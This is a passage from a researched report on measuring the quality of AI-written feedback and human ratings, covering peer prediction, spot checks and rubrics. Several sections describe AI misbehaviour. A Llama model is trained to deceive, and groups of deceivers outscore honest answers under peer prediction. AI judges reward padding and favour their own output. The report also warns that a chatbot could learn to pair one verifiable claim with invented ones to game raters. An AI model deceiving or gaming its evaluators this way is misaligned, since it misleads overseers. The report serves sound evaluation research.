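Setting the abstract aside clearly helped, but a single score is still weak evidence. Someone who used it to pick the human review over GPT-4's would be right 64% of the time. Averaging over 20 papers would raise that to about 95%, if the papers were independent.

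It is also uncertain how much of the difference reflects quality. Lu and colleagues assumed that the human reviews were better, and every score measured how well a review predicted a different, human-written one. Human reviews may predict each other better because people share habits that GPT-4 lacks. The researchers first had a language model rewrite all the reviews in a standard form, which removes differences in style but not shared opinions about what deserves criticism.

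### Comparing the score with an AI judge

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure AI-written judgements. Its measure, GEM, is the improvement in prediction described above, including the subtraction. A variant, GEM-S, discounts information already in the abstract.

The first test compared the measures with an instructor's grades. Students in a graduate machine learning class had written about 180 evaluations of 30 project proposals, and the instructor had graded the quality of each evaluation as A, B or C. The correlation with these grades was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.54 for GPT-4o, which scored the evaluations directly as an AI judge.

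GPT-4o did slightly better on that test, but its scores were easier to manipulate. The researchers altered human reviews of 300 conference papers and measured the change in the average score in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete every other sentence and have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
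| Replace it with an AI review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Have GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Add stock sentences without content | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The AI judge gave higher scores to reviews written without seeing the paper than to reviews by people who had seen it. It also gave higher scores for empty sentences, as the human experts in the padding trial did. GEM and GEM-S did not give higher scores in either case.

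The gap-filling test comes closest to testing for vagueness, because the altered review keeps its length and style but loses half its original content. The AI judge was more sensitive than either measure on this test. GEM-S fell by only 0.21 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen original would score higher than a randomly chosen altered review only about 56% of the time. A developer might benefit from using both methods, since they fail on different kinds of text.

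A review's score also depends on what the measure excludes. Several large language models outscored the average human reviewer on GEM and GEM-S. When Xu and colleagues also excluded the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' own authors had stated, human reviewers scored highest. The researchers suggest that the models were good at repeating what authors had said about their own work, which human reviewers often don't bother to do. Such comments are specific and accurate but contain little of the reviewer's own judgement.

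GEM needs other reviews to compare against, and at least some of them must contain original human judgements. If every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, GPT-4o might unfairly get the highest score. This is a realistic concern because Weixin Liang estimated that the share of AI-written text in reviews at machine learning conferences rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, but found no significant rise at the *Nature* journals studied.

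### Peer prediction on AI answers

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to judge answers from AI models. A small language model, the predictor, predicts one AI's answer with and without seeing another's. The AI whose answer was shown earns credit for any improvement in the prediction. The predictor doesn't need to know the right answer.

The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones, and the model recovered most of the lost accuracy. The scores came from a predictor with only 135 million parameters, yet they were more useful for this training than direct verdicts from a judge with 7 billion.

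Larger predictors often did worse at detecting deception. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable predictor can work out much of an answer alone, so another AI's answer makes little difference to its predictions, whether honest or not. A weak predictor depends more on the answer it is given, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and earns a lower score.

The method had trouble when deception was common. In one experiment, four copies of the same Llama model answered questions, and one, two or three of them were told to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones with one deceiver but higher with two or three. The deceivers' answers helped predict each other, much as the three raters who judged tone agreed with each other. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, honest answers still scored higher when half the group was deceptive,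 but results were mixed with three deceivers out of four.

The correlation between average scores and actual accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is discouraging for scoring comments on essays, which have more in common with the humanities than with mathematics.

Even a scheme that encourages honest reports may be a poor measure of who is accurate. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) used simulated and real peer grades to test whether payments matched the quality of each student's grading. Most of the schemes did badly compared with simple alternatives, and those that measured quality best were easy for strategic students to exploit. Fairness on average isn't enough because, as they point out, an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not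 the same as a B. Adding a statistical model of how students grade made some schemes both better at measuring quality and harder to exploit.

### Agreeing on something easier

The raters who judged tone did so by habit, but under peer prediction they could also have a financial reason to do so. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) points out that raters can see many things at a glance, such as an essay's length, formatting or number of grammatical mistakes. These signals may make it very easy for raters to agree even if they are useless for judging quality.

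Suppose a scheme pays each of two raters 10 cents whenever they agree. Careful readers who are right 80% of the time agree on 68% of texts, so they earn an average of 6.8 cents for the work of reading each one. If everyone calls long comments specific and short ones vague, they always agree and earn 10 cents for almost no work. A rater who went back to careful reading would gain nothing, because the others would still be judging by length.

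More elaborate schemes reduce the reward for unsurprising agreement, but Gao and colleagues prove that this can't solve the problem in general. Their argument applies to any scheme that works only from the raters' reports, without advance information about how those reports should be distributed. If a low-effort signal has exactly the same statistical pattern as careful judgements, the scheme has to reward both equally, since the reports look identical. Every rater is then better off using that signal, because reading carefully takes more effort.

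The proof shows that such situations exist, but it doesn't show that raters will always take advantage of them. In some experiments, people reported honestly under peer prediction, while in another they settled on uninformative answers. Raters who never communicate may also find it hard to agree on a signal, though tone and length are obvious candidates.

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme. A trusted evaluator checks each report with probability p, and the rater earns a bonus for agreeing with the evaluator. Unchecked reports earn a fixed amount, regardless of what other raters said. To stop raters from profiting by always giving the same label, the scheme can reduce the bonus when a rater's label for one text matches the trusted label for a different text. A rater who calls every text specific then gains nothing on average.

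Careful work pays if

p × (extra bonus from careful work) > cost of the effort.

For example, suppose the full bonus is 50 cents. A careful rater agrees with the trusted evaluator 80% of the time, and a rater who judges by length agrees 50% of the time, so careful reading earns an average of 15 cents more per checked text. If the rater values the extra effort at 3 cents per text, checking more than one text in five makes careful reading worthwhile.

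Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions and for all the peer-prediction schemes they knew of, adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed. Under peer prediction, a rater who expects everyone else to report length loses money by being honest, so the checks must also make up for that loss. With a fixed payment instead, the other raters' reports don't affect a rater's pay. In practice, the bonus has to be large enough to motivate people, and the trusted evaluator's judgements must reflect quality more closely than an easily observed signal such as length does.

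### How much a small verified sample can tell you

Spot checks are useful even if nobody's pay depends on them. If a trusted evaluator checks a random sample of labels, the share that are wrong estimates the error rate for the whole collection, with a margin of error that depends mainly on sample size.

Suppose a developer checks 100 labels and finds 20 wrong. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 13% to 29%. With 80 wrong labels out of 400, it narrows to between 16% and 24%. These intervals are practically the same whether the sample comes from 10,000 labels or a million. If all 30 labels in a smaller sample are correct, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 10%.

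Checking even 20 labels would probably have exposed the raters who judged tone, which a huge number of unverified labels could not have done. The agreement rates implied that A was 80% accurate, or right on about 16 labels out of 20, but A's true accuracy on specificity was 50%, or about 10. If the developer requires at least 14 correct labels, a rater with 50% accuracy will pass about 6% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy will fail about 9% of the time.

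Estimating how many vague texts the raters miss takes a larger sample when few texts are vague. If one text in ten is vague, a random sample of 100 will contain about ten vague texts. If the raters catch seven of those ten, their estimated hit rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 89%.

The developer could instead sample separately from the texts that raters flagged and those they didn't. Suppose raters flag 1,500 of 10,000 texts. The developer checks 100 from each group and finds that 50 of the flagged texts and 3 of the unflagged ones are vague. That implies raters caught about 750 vague texts and missed about 255, a hit rate of 75%. But 3 in 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 8.5%, so raters could have missed from about 90 to 720. Even if the 750 is exactly right, the hit rate could be between 51% and 90%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged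 texts, so the developer should draw most further samples from that group.

All of this depends on the sample being random and the evaluator being right. If the evaluator is right 90% of the time and makes independent errors, a rater with 80% accuracy will match the evaluator on only 74% of texts. A developer who knows the evaluator's error rate can correct for that, but no formula can correct for an evaluator who likes warm comments as much as the raters do. Experience alone isn't much protection, since padding led even senior reviewers to give higher scores.

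### Waiting to see what happens

Researchers can sometimes check judgments against later events, which don't depend on anyone's taste. In one dataset that Subramanian and colleagues used, three doctors had independently judged 75 mammograms, and biopsies later showed who was right. If the doctors had shared a mistaken idea of what cancer looks like, they would have agreed with each other, but the biopsies would have shown that they were wrong. The shoppers who lowered their ratings after learning what they had really bought provided a similar check on a chatbot's claims.

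Comments on writing have no definitive test comparable to a biopsy in medicine. The closest substitute is whether the writer's next draft improves, but that depends on much besides the comment. If 60% of drafts improved after a specific comment and 50% after a vague one, a researcher would need about 385 drafts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researcher would also have to assign the comments at random, because teachers who write specific comments may help their students in other ways.

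Someone also has to judge whether the new draft is better, and a rater who rewards length when judging comments may reward it again when judging essays. The outcome is more useful if the researcher can define it narrowly. For example, if the comment was that the student never answers people who call nuclear power unsafe, the researcher can check whether the next draft answers them.

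## Rating tasks that help raters notice missing content

Most raters in the earlier experiments gave an overall score or picked the better of two answers, so the task didn't prompt them to look for missing content. Researchers have tried several ways to change this, but they mostly wanted to catch factual errors and seldom included a comparison group that rated in the ordinary way.

### Separate questions about one comment

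Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, collected AI feedback on very short stories, most of which they had damaged on purpose. They swapped two sentences, deleted one, or had a program translate the story into German and back ten times. The eight language models they tested are out of date, but their rating task is still useful. Sixty-four people rated 1,920 pieces of feedback, with three people judging each piece.

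To make sure that raters read the story carefully, the researchers had each of them write their own advice to the story's author before seeing the AI's feedback. This step may also help raters notice what is missing, because someone who has just written that the ending makes no sense will probably notice if the AI doesn't mention it. The researchers didn't test the step separately.

Raters then answered several questions about the feedback. The table shows how well they agreed and the average score (from 0 to 1) for feedback from GPT-4, one of the better models.

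| What raters judged | Alpha | GPT-4's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feedback about this story, or could it fit another? | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Are its criticisms correct? | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Does it address the story's biggest problem? | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Does it address the damage done to the story? | 0.40 | 0.59 |

Raters answered the first question, the transfer test, under instructions to ignore whether the feedback was accurate or helpful. Two raters gave the same answer 89% of the time. If their errors were independent and equally common for generic and specific feedback, each rater was right about 94% of the time, compared with about 77% for the workers who judged Meena's replies.

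The better result may not be due to the question. These raters had completed a tutorial and passed a quiz, and feedback that names a character is easy to recognise as specific. More than 80% of the feedback was specific, so the raters could have done much worse on the generic feedback without lowering their agreement much. Adding comments known to be generic would have shown how many of them the raters caught.

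Asking separate questions revealed a difference that a single score would have hidden. When the researchers asked the models for a bulleted list of feedback, specificity averaged 0.92 and the score for addressing the damage averaged 0.41. When they also told the models which kinds of problem to look for, specificity fell to 0.84 but the damage score rose to 0.51. A developer who measured only specificity would have chosen the first set of instructions, which was worse at finding the fault.

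The raters took a median of 82 seconds per piece of feedback, so three raters would spend about four minutes in total on each piece. Longer texts would take more time.

### Marking the passage that is wrong

A rater who gives one score for accuracy can skim. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) required raters to mark every factual error in computer-written basketball reports, label its type and write a correction. Three raters checked each of 21 reports, which averaged 289 words. They found 418 errors, about 20 per report.

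A rough estimate from the published counts is that each rater caught about 90% of the errors, assuming raters missed errors independently. At least two raters agreed on the type of 397 errors, and the third rater missed 103 of those entirely. Crowd workers in the study of assertive chatbots caught a far smaller share of errors.

The basketball raters also had advantages. All three followed the sport, could look up the statistics, and spent about 25 minutes on each report. The 90% is probably too high, because the count leaves out any error that two or three raters missed. Thomson and Reiter marked the reports themselves and found much the same errors, but they might have missed the same difficult ones the raters did.

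Checking this thoroughly is expensive. At $8 per rater plus Amazon's 20% fee, three raters cost about $29 per report, and the researchers spent another half hour combining the raters' work. That may be reasonable for a small test set, but checking 100,000 training examples would cost almost $3 million.

The method also does little to penalise vague text. "The team played with real heart" contains no wrong number to mark, so a report full of such sentences would appear almost error-free. Raters could label a statement "not checkable", but they did so for only six of the 418 errors. The label covered claims that were impossible to check or would take too long to check. One example was a player's scoring average for "the season so far", which is specific but missing from the available statistics.

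LaMDA's groundedness score had the same gap. A developer could close it in this task by having raters also count the correct claims. If two answers each contain two errors, but one makes 20 checkable claims and the other makes three, the first gives the reader 18 correct claims and the second gives only one.

Software that extracts claims can have the same weakness. Thomson and Reiter tested a program that picks out facts from a basketball report and compares them with the game's data. It found 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names, and it couldn't detect other kinds of error. The program could recognise "scored 30 points" but would struggle with "posted a double-double", which means reaching ten or more in two of five statistics. Claims it doesn't extract don't affect the accuracy score, so training a chatbot on that score could teach it to write sentences the program can't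 interpret.

### Scales with an example for each level

If raters disagree about what "somewhat specific" means, a developer can describe each level of the rating scale and give examples. In *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books*, Rai and Kovashka (2026) wrote such a scale for AI feedback on rock climbing and other sports.

| Level | What the feedback contains |
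|---|---|
| 1 | Only vague or generic statements |
| 2 | How the athlete moved or how good the movement was, but not both |
| 3 | A connection between the movement and its quality |
| 4 | Also a cause, an effect or the timing |

A comment that a climber hesitates and takes too short a step towards a high hold reaches level 3. If the comment adds that this leaves the climber without the momentum to grab the hold, it reaches level 4.

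The two researchers rated existing expert feedback with their own scale and still disagreed on 11 of 24 comments, though eight of those were by only one level. Their weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as worse than small ones, was 0.28. They agreed more on a three-level scale for whether an athlete could act on the feedback, with a kappa of 0.60 on 14 comments. The samples are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

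Their specificity scale also doesn't require the explanation to be correct, so a rater who follows it literally would give an invented cause the highest mark.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem in its rubric for feedback to programming students who had described in plain English what a piece of code does. The researchers considered four levels for each criterion but couldn't distinguish them reliably, so they used three. The table paraphrases their criterion for acknowledging what a student got right. The last column applies it to three of the earlier comments on the nuclear power essay.

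| Points | How the feedback treats the student's work | Comment on the essay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Identifies important things the student got right | The praise for dealing with coal, solar and wind first |
| 1 | Uses general praise such as "Good job", or dwells on minor points | "A thoughtful, well-organised piece with a strong voice." |
| 0 | Praises something wrong or missing, or ignores what is right | "Your figure for the cost of a new reactor makes the case concrete." |

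The rubric ranks vague praise above invented praise, which the transfer test alone can't do. It also gives raters a reason to check the student's work before giving full marks to a detailed compliment.

Three of the researchers scored 360 pieces of feedback, some from teaching assistants and some from an AI model. They first did three practice rounds of 20 pieces and discussed their disagreements after every round. On the criterion in the table, each pair of raters gave the same score 71% to 78% of the time. They differed by two points on 14% to 21% of the feedback, and by one point on only 5% to 11%.

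This pattern suggests that vagueness wasn't the raters' main difficulty. A two-point gap means one rater gave full marks for acknowledging the student's work and another gave none. If both had thought the feedback was merely vague, each would have given it one point, so they must have disagreed about whether it acknowledged anything correctly. More examples of vague praise probably wouldn't resolve that disagreement, but asking each rater to quote the praise and the part of the student's answer it refers to might.

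The full rubric has five criteria worth two points each, so feedback that gets a zero for invented praise could still earn 8 out of 10. Chen and colleagues found that totals of 8 or more were generally acceptable, but that a zero on any one criterion made the feedback unacceptable. A developer should therefore reject feedback with a zero, whatever its total.

Neither study tested its scale without the examples, so we don't know how much the examples helped. The number of levels may matter less than one might expect. *GENIE Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation* (Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that results were about equally stable from day to day whether raters answered yes or no or used a five-point scale. However, those raters were judging whether answers were correct, not whether they were vague.

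### Selecting raters and watching their work

Better instructions don't help much if raters ignore them. Thomson and Reiter therefore tested each candidate on a report with known errors, and accepted only those who found at least 70% of them. Of 18 candidates, ten made no effort, four tried but failed, and four passed. Three of the four who passed took the job.

The 70% rule counts only hits, so someone who marked every word could pass. A qualifying test for vagueness should include specific comments as well as vague ones, and set a minimum d′ or a limit on false alarms. It should also be reasonably long, because with 20 known errors, someone who normally finds 60% would still reach 70% about one time in four.

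Raters can pass a test and then work carelessly. Khashabi and colleagues found that some raters chose correct labels at first and arbitrary ones later. These raters were few, but they could complete up to half of all the tasks, perhaps because answering at random is quick.

The researchers therefore built their system, GENIE, to keep testing raters throughout the job. About one item in twenty contained an answer known to be correct, to identify raters who reject everything. About one in twenty contained a correct answer to a different question, to identify raters who approve everything. In an evaluation of machine translation, the researchers removed five of 88 raters based on these tests.

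They also ran simulations to find out how many test items they needed. Their system estimated each rater's accuracy and flagged a rater as careless only with at least 99% certainty. Versions that started with realistic assumptions about raters caught 12% to 33% of careless ones after one to four test items, but 77% to 100% after five to 14. If one item in ten is a test, a rater has to label about 50 items before taking five tests. A developer who removes a careless rater should therefore discard that rater's earlier labels too.

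The test items use up a tenth of the labelling budget, but GENIE saved money by having only one person label each text. For the same number of labels, this gave a steadier average score than having three people label a third as many texts. A developer who only wants to compare two chatbots can therefore do without repeated labels. But methods based on agreement between raters won't work if no two raters label the same text, so the test items become essential.

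Like the mismatched outputs described earlier, GENIE's tests catch careless raters but not careful ones who overlook vague text. A developer would need matched pairs to identify those careful raters.

### Prompting reviewers to be specific

The largest experiment on vague comments took place at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*) randomly chose about half of the conference's 44,831 peer reviews to receive automated feedback. Like raters who have to explain their scores, peer reviewers rate a paper and write down their reasons.

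A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could send reviewers private suggestions about an hour after they submitted a review. Most of the suggestions concerned vague comments. For example, when one reviewer asked for more detail about an experimental setup, the system sent a suggestion to clarify whether that meant the hardware, the software versions or the training settings. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions. The researchers designed the system to improve the points a reviewer had already made, not to add new ones.

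| | Feedback group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews updated | 26.6% of those that received suggestions | 9.4% |
| Average increase in review length | 21 words | 7 words |
| Average length of the authors' reply | 855 words | 807 words |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% (not a significant difference) |

The 26.6% excludes reviews in the feedback group that received no suggestions, usually because the system rated them good enough already. Even if none of those reviewers changed anything, 22.4% of the whole group updated their reviews, 13 percentage points more than in the control group. So the suggestions prompted people to revise.

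It is less clear how much the reviews improved. Reviewers who updated their reviews after receiving suggestions added 80 words on average, but they chose to update and may have been more conscientious than those who didn't. Being assigned to the feedback group added only 14 words on average.

Two AI researchers also compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had selected these reviews from those where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Zou and Thakkar do not mention this selection in the conference's summary, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, where they write that the feedback improved quality "in 89% of the cases".

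Only 23.6% of the reviewers who received suggestions used any of them. If 89% of their reviews improved, about a fifth of all the reviews that received suggestions got better. Length may also have influenced the judges, and they didn't compare these revisions with the ones that control reviewers made unprompted.

Reviewers used the suggestions in different ways. In one published example, a reviewer had complained that a paper relied on a strong assumption. After the system prompted the reviewer to explain why that mattered, the reviewer named two earlier papers that had gone beyond the assumption and cited an appendix in one of them, which anyone can look up.

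Another reviewer had complained that a method was tested only on classifying images. The system suggested asking how the method could be adapted to detect objects and offered sample wording, which the reviewer pasted into the review. The revised comment is longer and may be more useful to the authors, but it contains no new observation by the reviewer. Thakkar and colleagues present both cases as examples of successful feedback, and they don't report checking whether the details that reviewers added were true.

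The prompts had no clear effect on the ratings. Reviewers in the feedback group were slightly more likely to change at least one score during the review period (8.1% compared with 7.5%), but the average change didn't differ significantly between the groups. Some reviewers may have raised their scores while others lowered them. Better reasons won't improve a reward model unless they also lead raters to choose differently.

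The system costs about 50 cents per review, much less than having three people mark every error. A developer could try something similar with preference labels. When a rater says they chose an answer because it was "more detailed", the system could ask which detail decided the choice and whether the rater had checked it.

### Assistants that give an opinion

An assistant that offers raters a verdict can pass on its own biases, especially if raters are as ready to agree as the people who endorsed the AI judge's reasoning in the bullshit study. The assistant can leave the judgement to raters by asking them for a reason instead.

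Chen and colleagues found such a bias when they gave their rubric to OpenAI's o1, a now-outdated model that had also written some of the feedback. It scored its own feedback higher than the researchers did, and the teaching assistants' feedback lower. Two researchers gave the same score about 79% of the time, while o1 matched a researcher about 69% of the time. The detailed rubric didn't remove the bias, though o1 hadn't taken part in the practice rounds. If raters had seen o1's scores and deferred to them, its feedback would have gained an unfair advantage.

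AI assistance may also make raters more generous. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of ICLR reviews in which scores from AI-assisted reviews were about 0.14 points higher than those from human reviews of the same paper. But the reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more generous to begin with.

A randomised experiment found almost no such effect. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied ICML 2026, another machine learning conference. The conference randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned AI and others to one that allowed limited help from it. Scores, decisions and reviewers' confidence were nearly the same under both policies. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer.

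The groups differed less in practice than their policies did. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one use that it didn't allow. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the policies better than the effect of AI assistance. It also suggests that a developer can't rely on a ban to keep AI out of the ratings. Raters who consult the same chatbot may repeat its mistakes, and their agreement would hide those mistakes.

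Sources can also mislead raters who don't open them, since even random citations raised trust in the earlier experiment. A developer who shows sources beside claims could require raters to copy the sentence that supports each claim. That would take longer, but a rater couldn't complete the task just by noticing that a source exists.

### An illustration with two comments

The following steps combine several of these ideas. They are an illustration, not a tested method. For each pair of answers, the rater would:

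1. quote the most checkable claim in each answer, or write "none";
2. decide whether that claim would fit most other work on the same subject;
3. check the claim against the text or source;
4. choose the better answer.

Suppose a rater compares two comments on the student's paragraph about nuclear power. Comment A reads, "A thoughtful piece. Try to engage more with other points of view." Comment B reads, "You never say what technology solar and wind power still lack. Your figure for the cost of a new reactor makes the case concrete."

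| Step | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Quote a claim | "Try to engage more with other points of view." | "Your figure for the cost of a new reactor makes the case concrete." |
| Would it fit most other essays on nuclear power? | Yes | No |
| Check it | Fair: the student never answers the opponents | False: the paragraph contains no such figure |

A rater who follows Chen and colleagues in treating invented praise as worse than vague praise will choose A. That choice is debatable because B's first sentence is the most useful advice in either comment. The developer can keep that advice by recording the answers to every step as well as the final choice.

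The result also depends on which claim the rater quotes. If the rater had quoted B's first sentence, that claim would have passed the check and B would probably have won. A chatbot trained on such choices could learn to include one claim that is easy to verify and invent the rest. The developer could reduce this risk by having raters list all the checkable claims and letting a computer pick one at random to check.

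Even then, one check may not be enough. If an answer makes two checkable claims and one is invented, a rater who checks one claim at random will catch the invention half the time. If one of three claims is invented, the rater will catch it a third of the time. In the earlier example, raters who strongly favoured detail had to catch at least 41% of inventions to avoid rewarding them, so one check is enough for an answer with two claims but not for one with three.

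The first step, searching an answer for checkable claims, could make raters overvalue detail. They may mark an answer down for having few such claims, even when a short answer is all the user needs. The instructions should tell raters to count honest admissions, such as "the panel type isn't listed", as checkable claims.

A developer could test the steps by randomly assigning some raters to follow them and others simply to choose between answers. All the raters would compare vague answers with specific ones, half of which would contain a planted false detail. If the steps work, the raters who follow them should choose accurate specific answers more often than the other raters do, and false ones less often. If they choose both more often, the steps have made raters favour detail without making them better at checking it.
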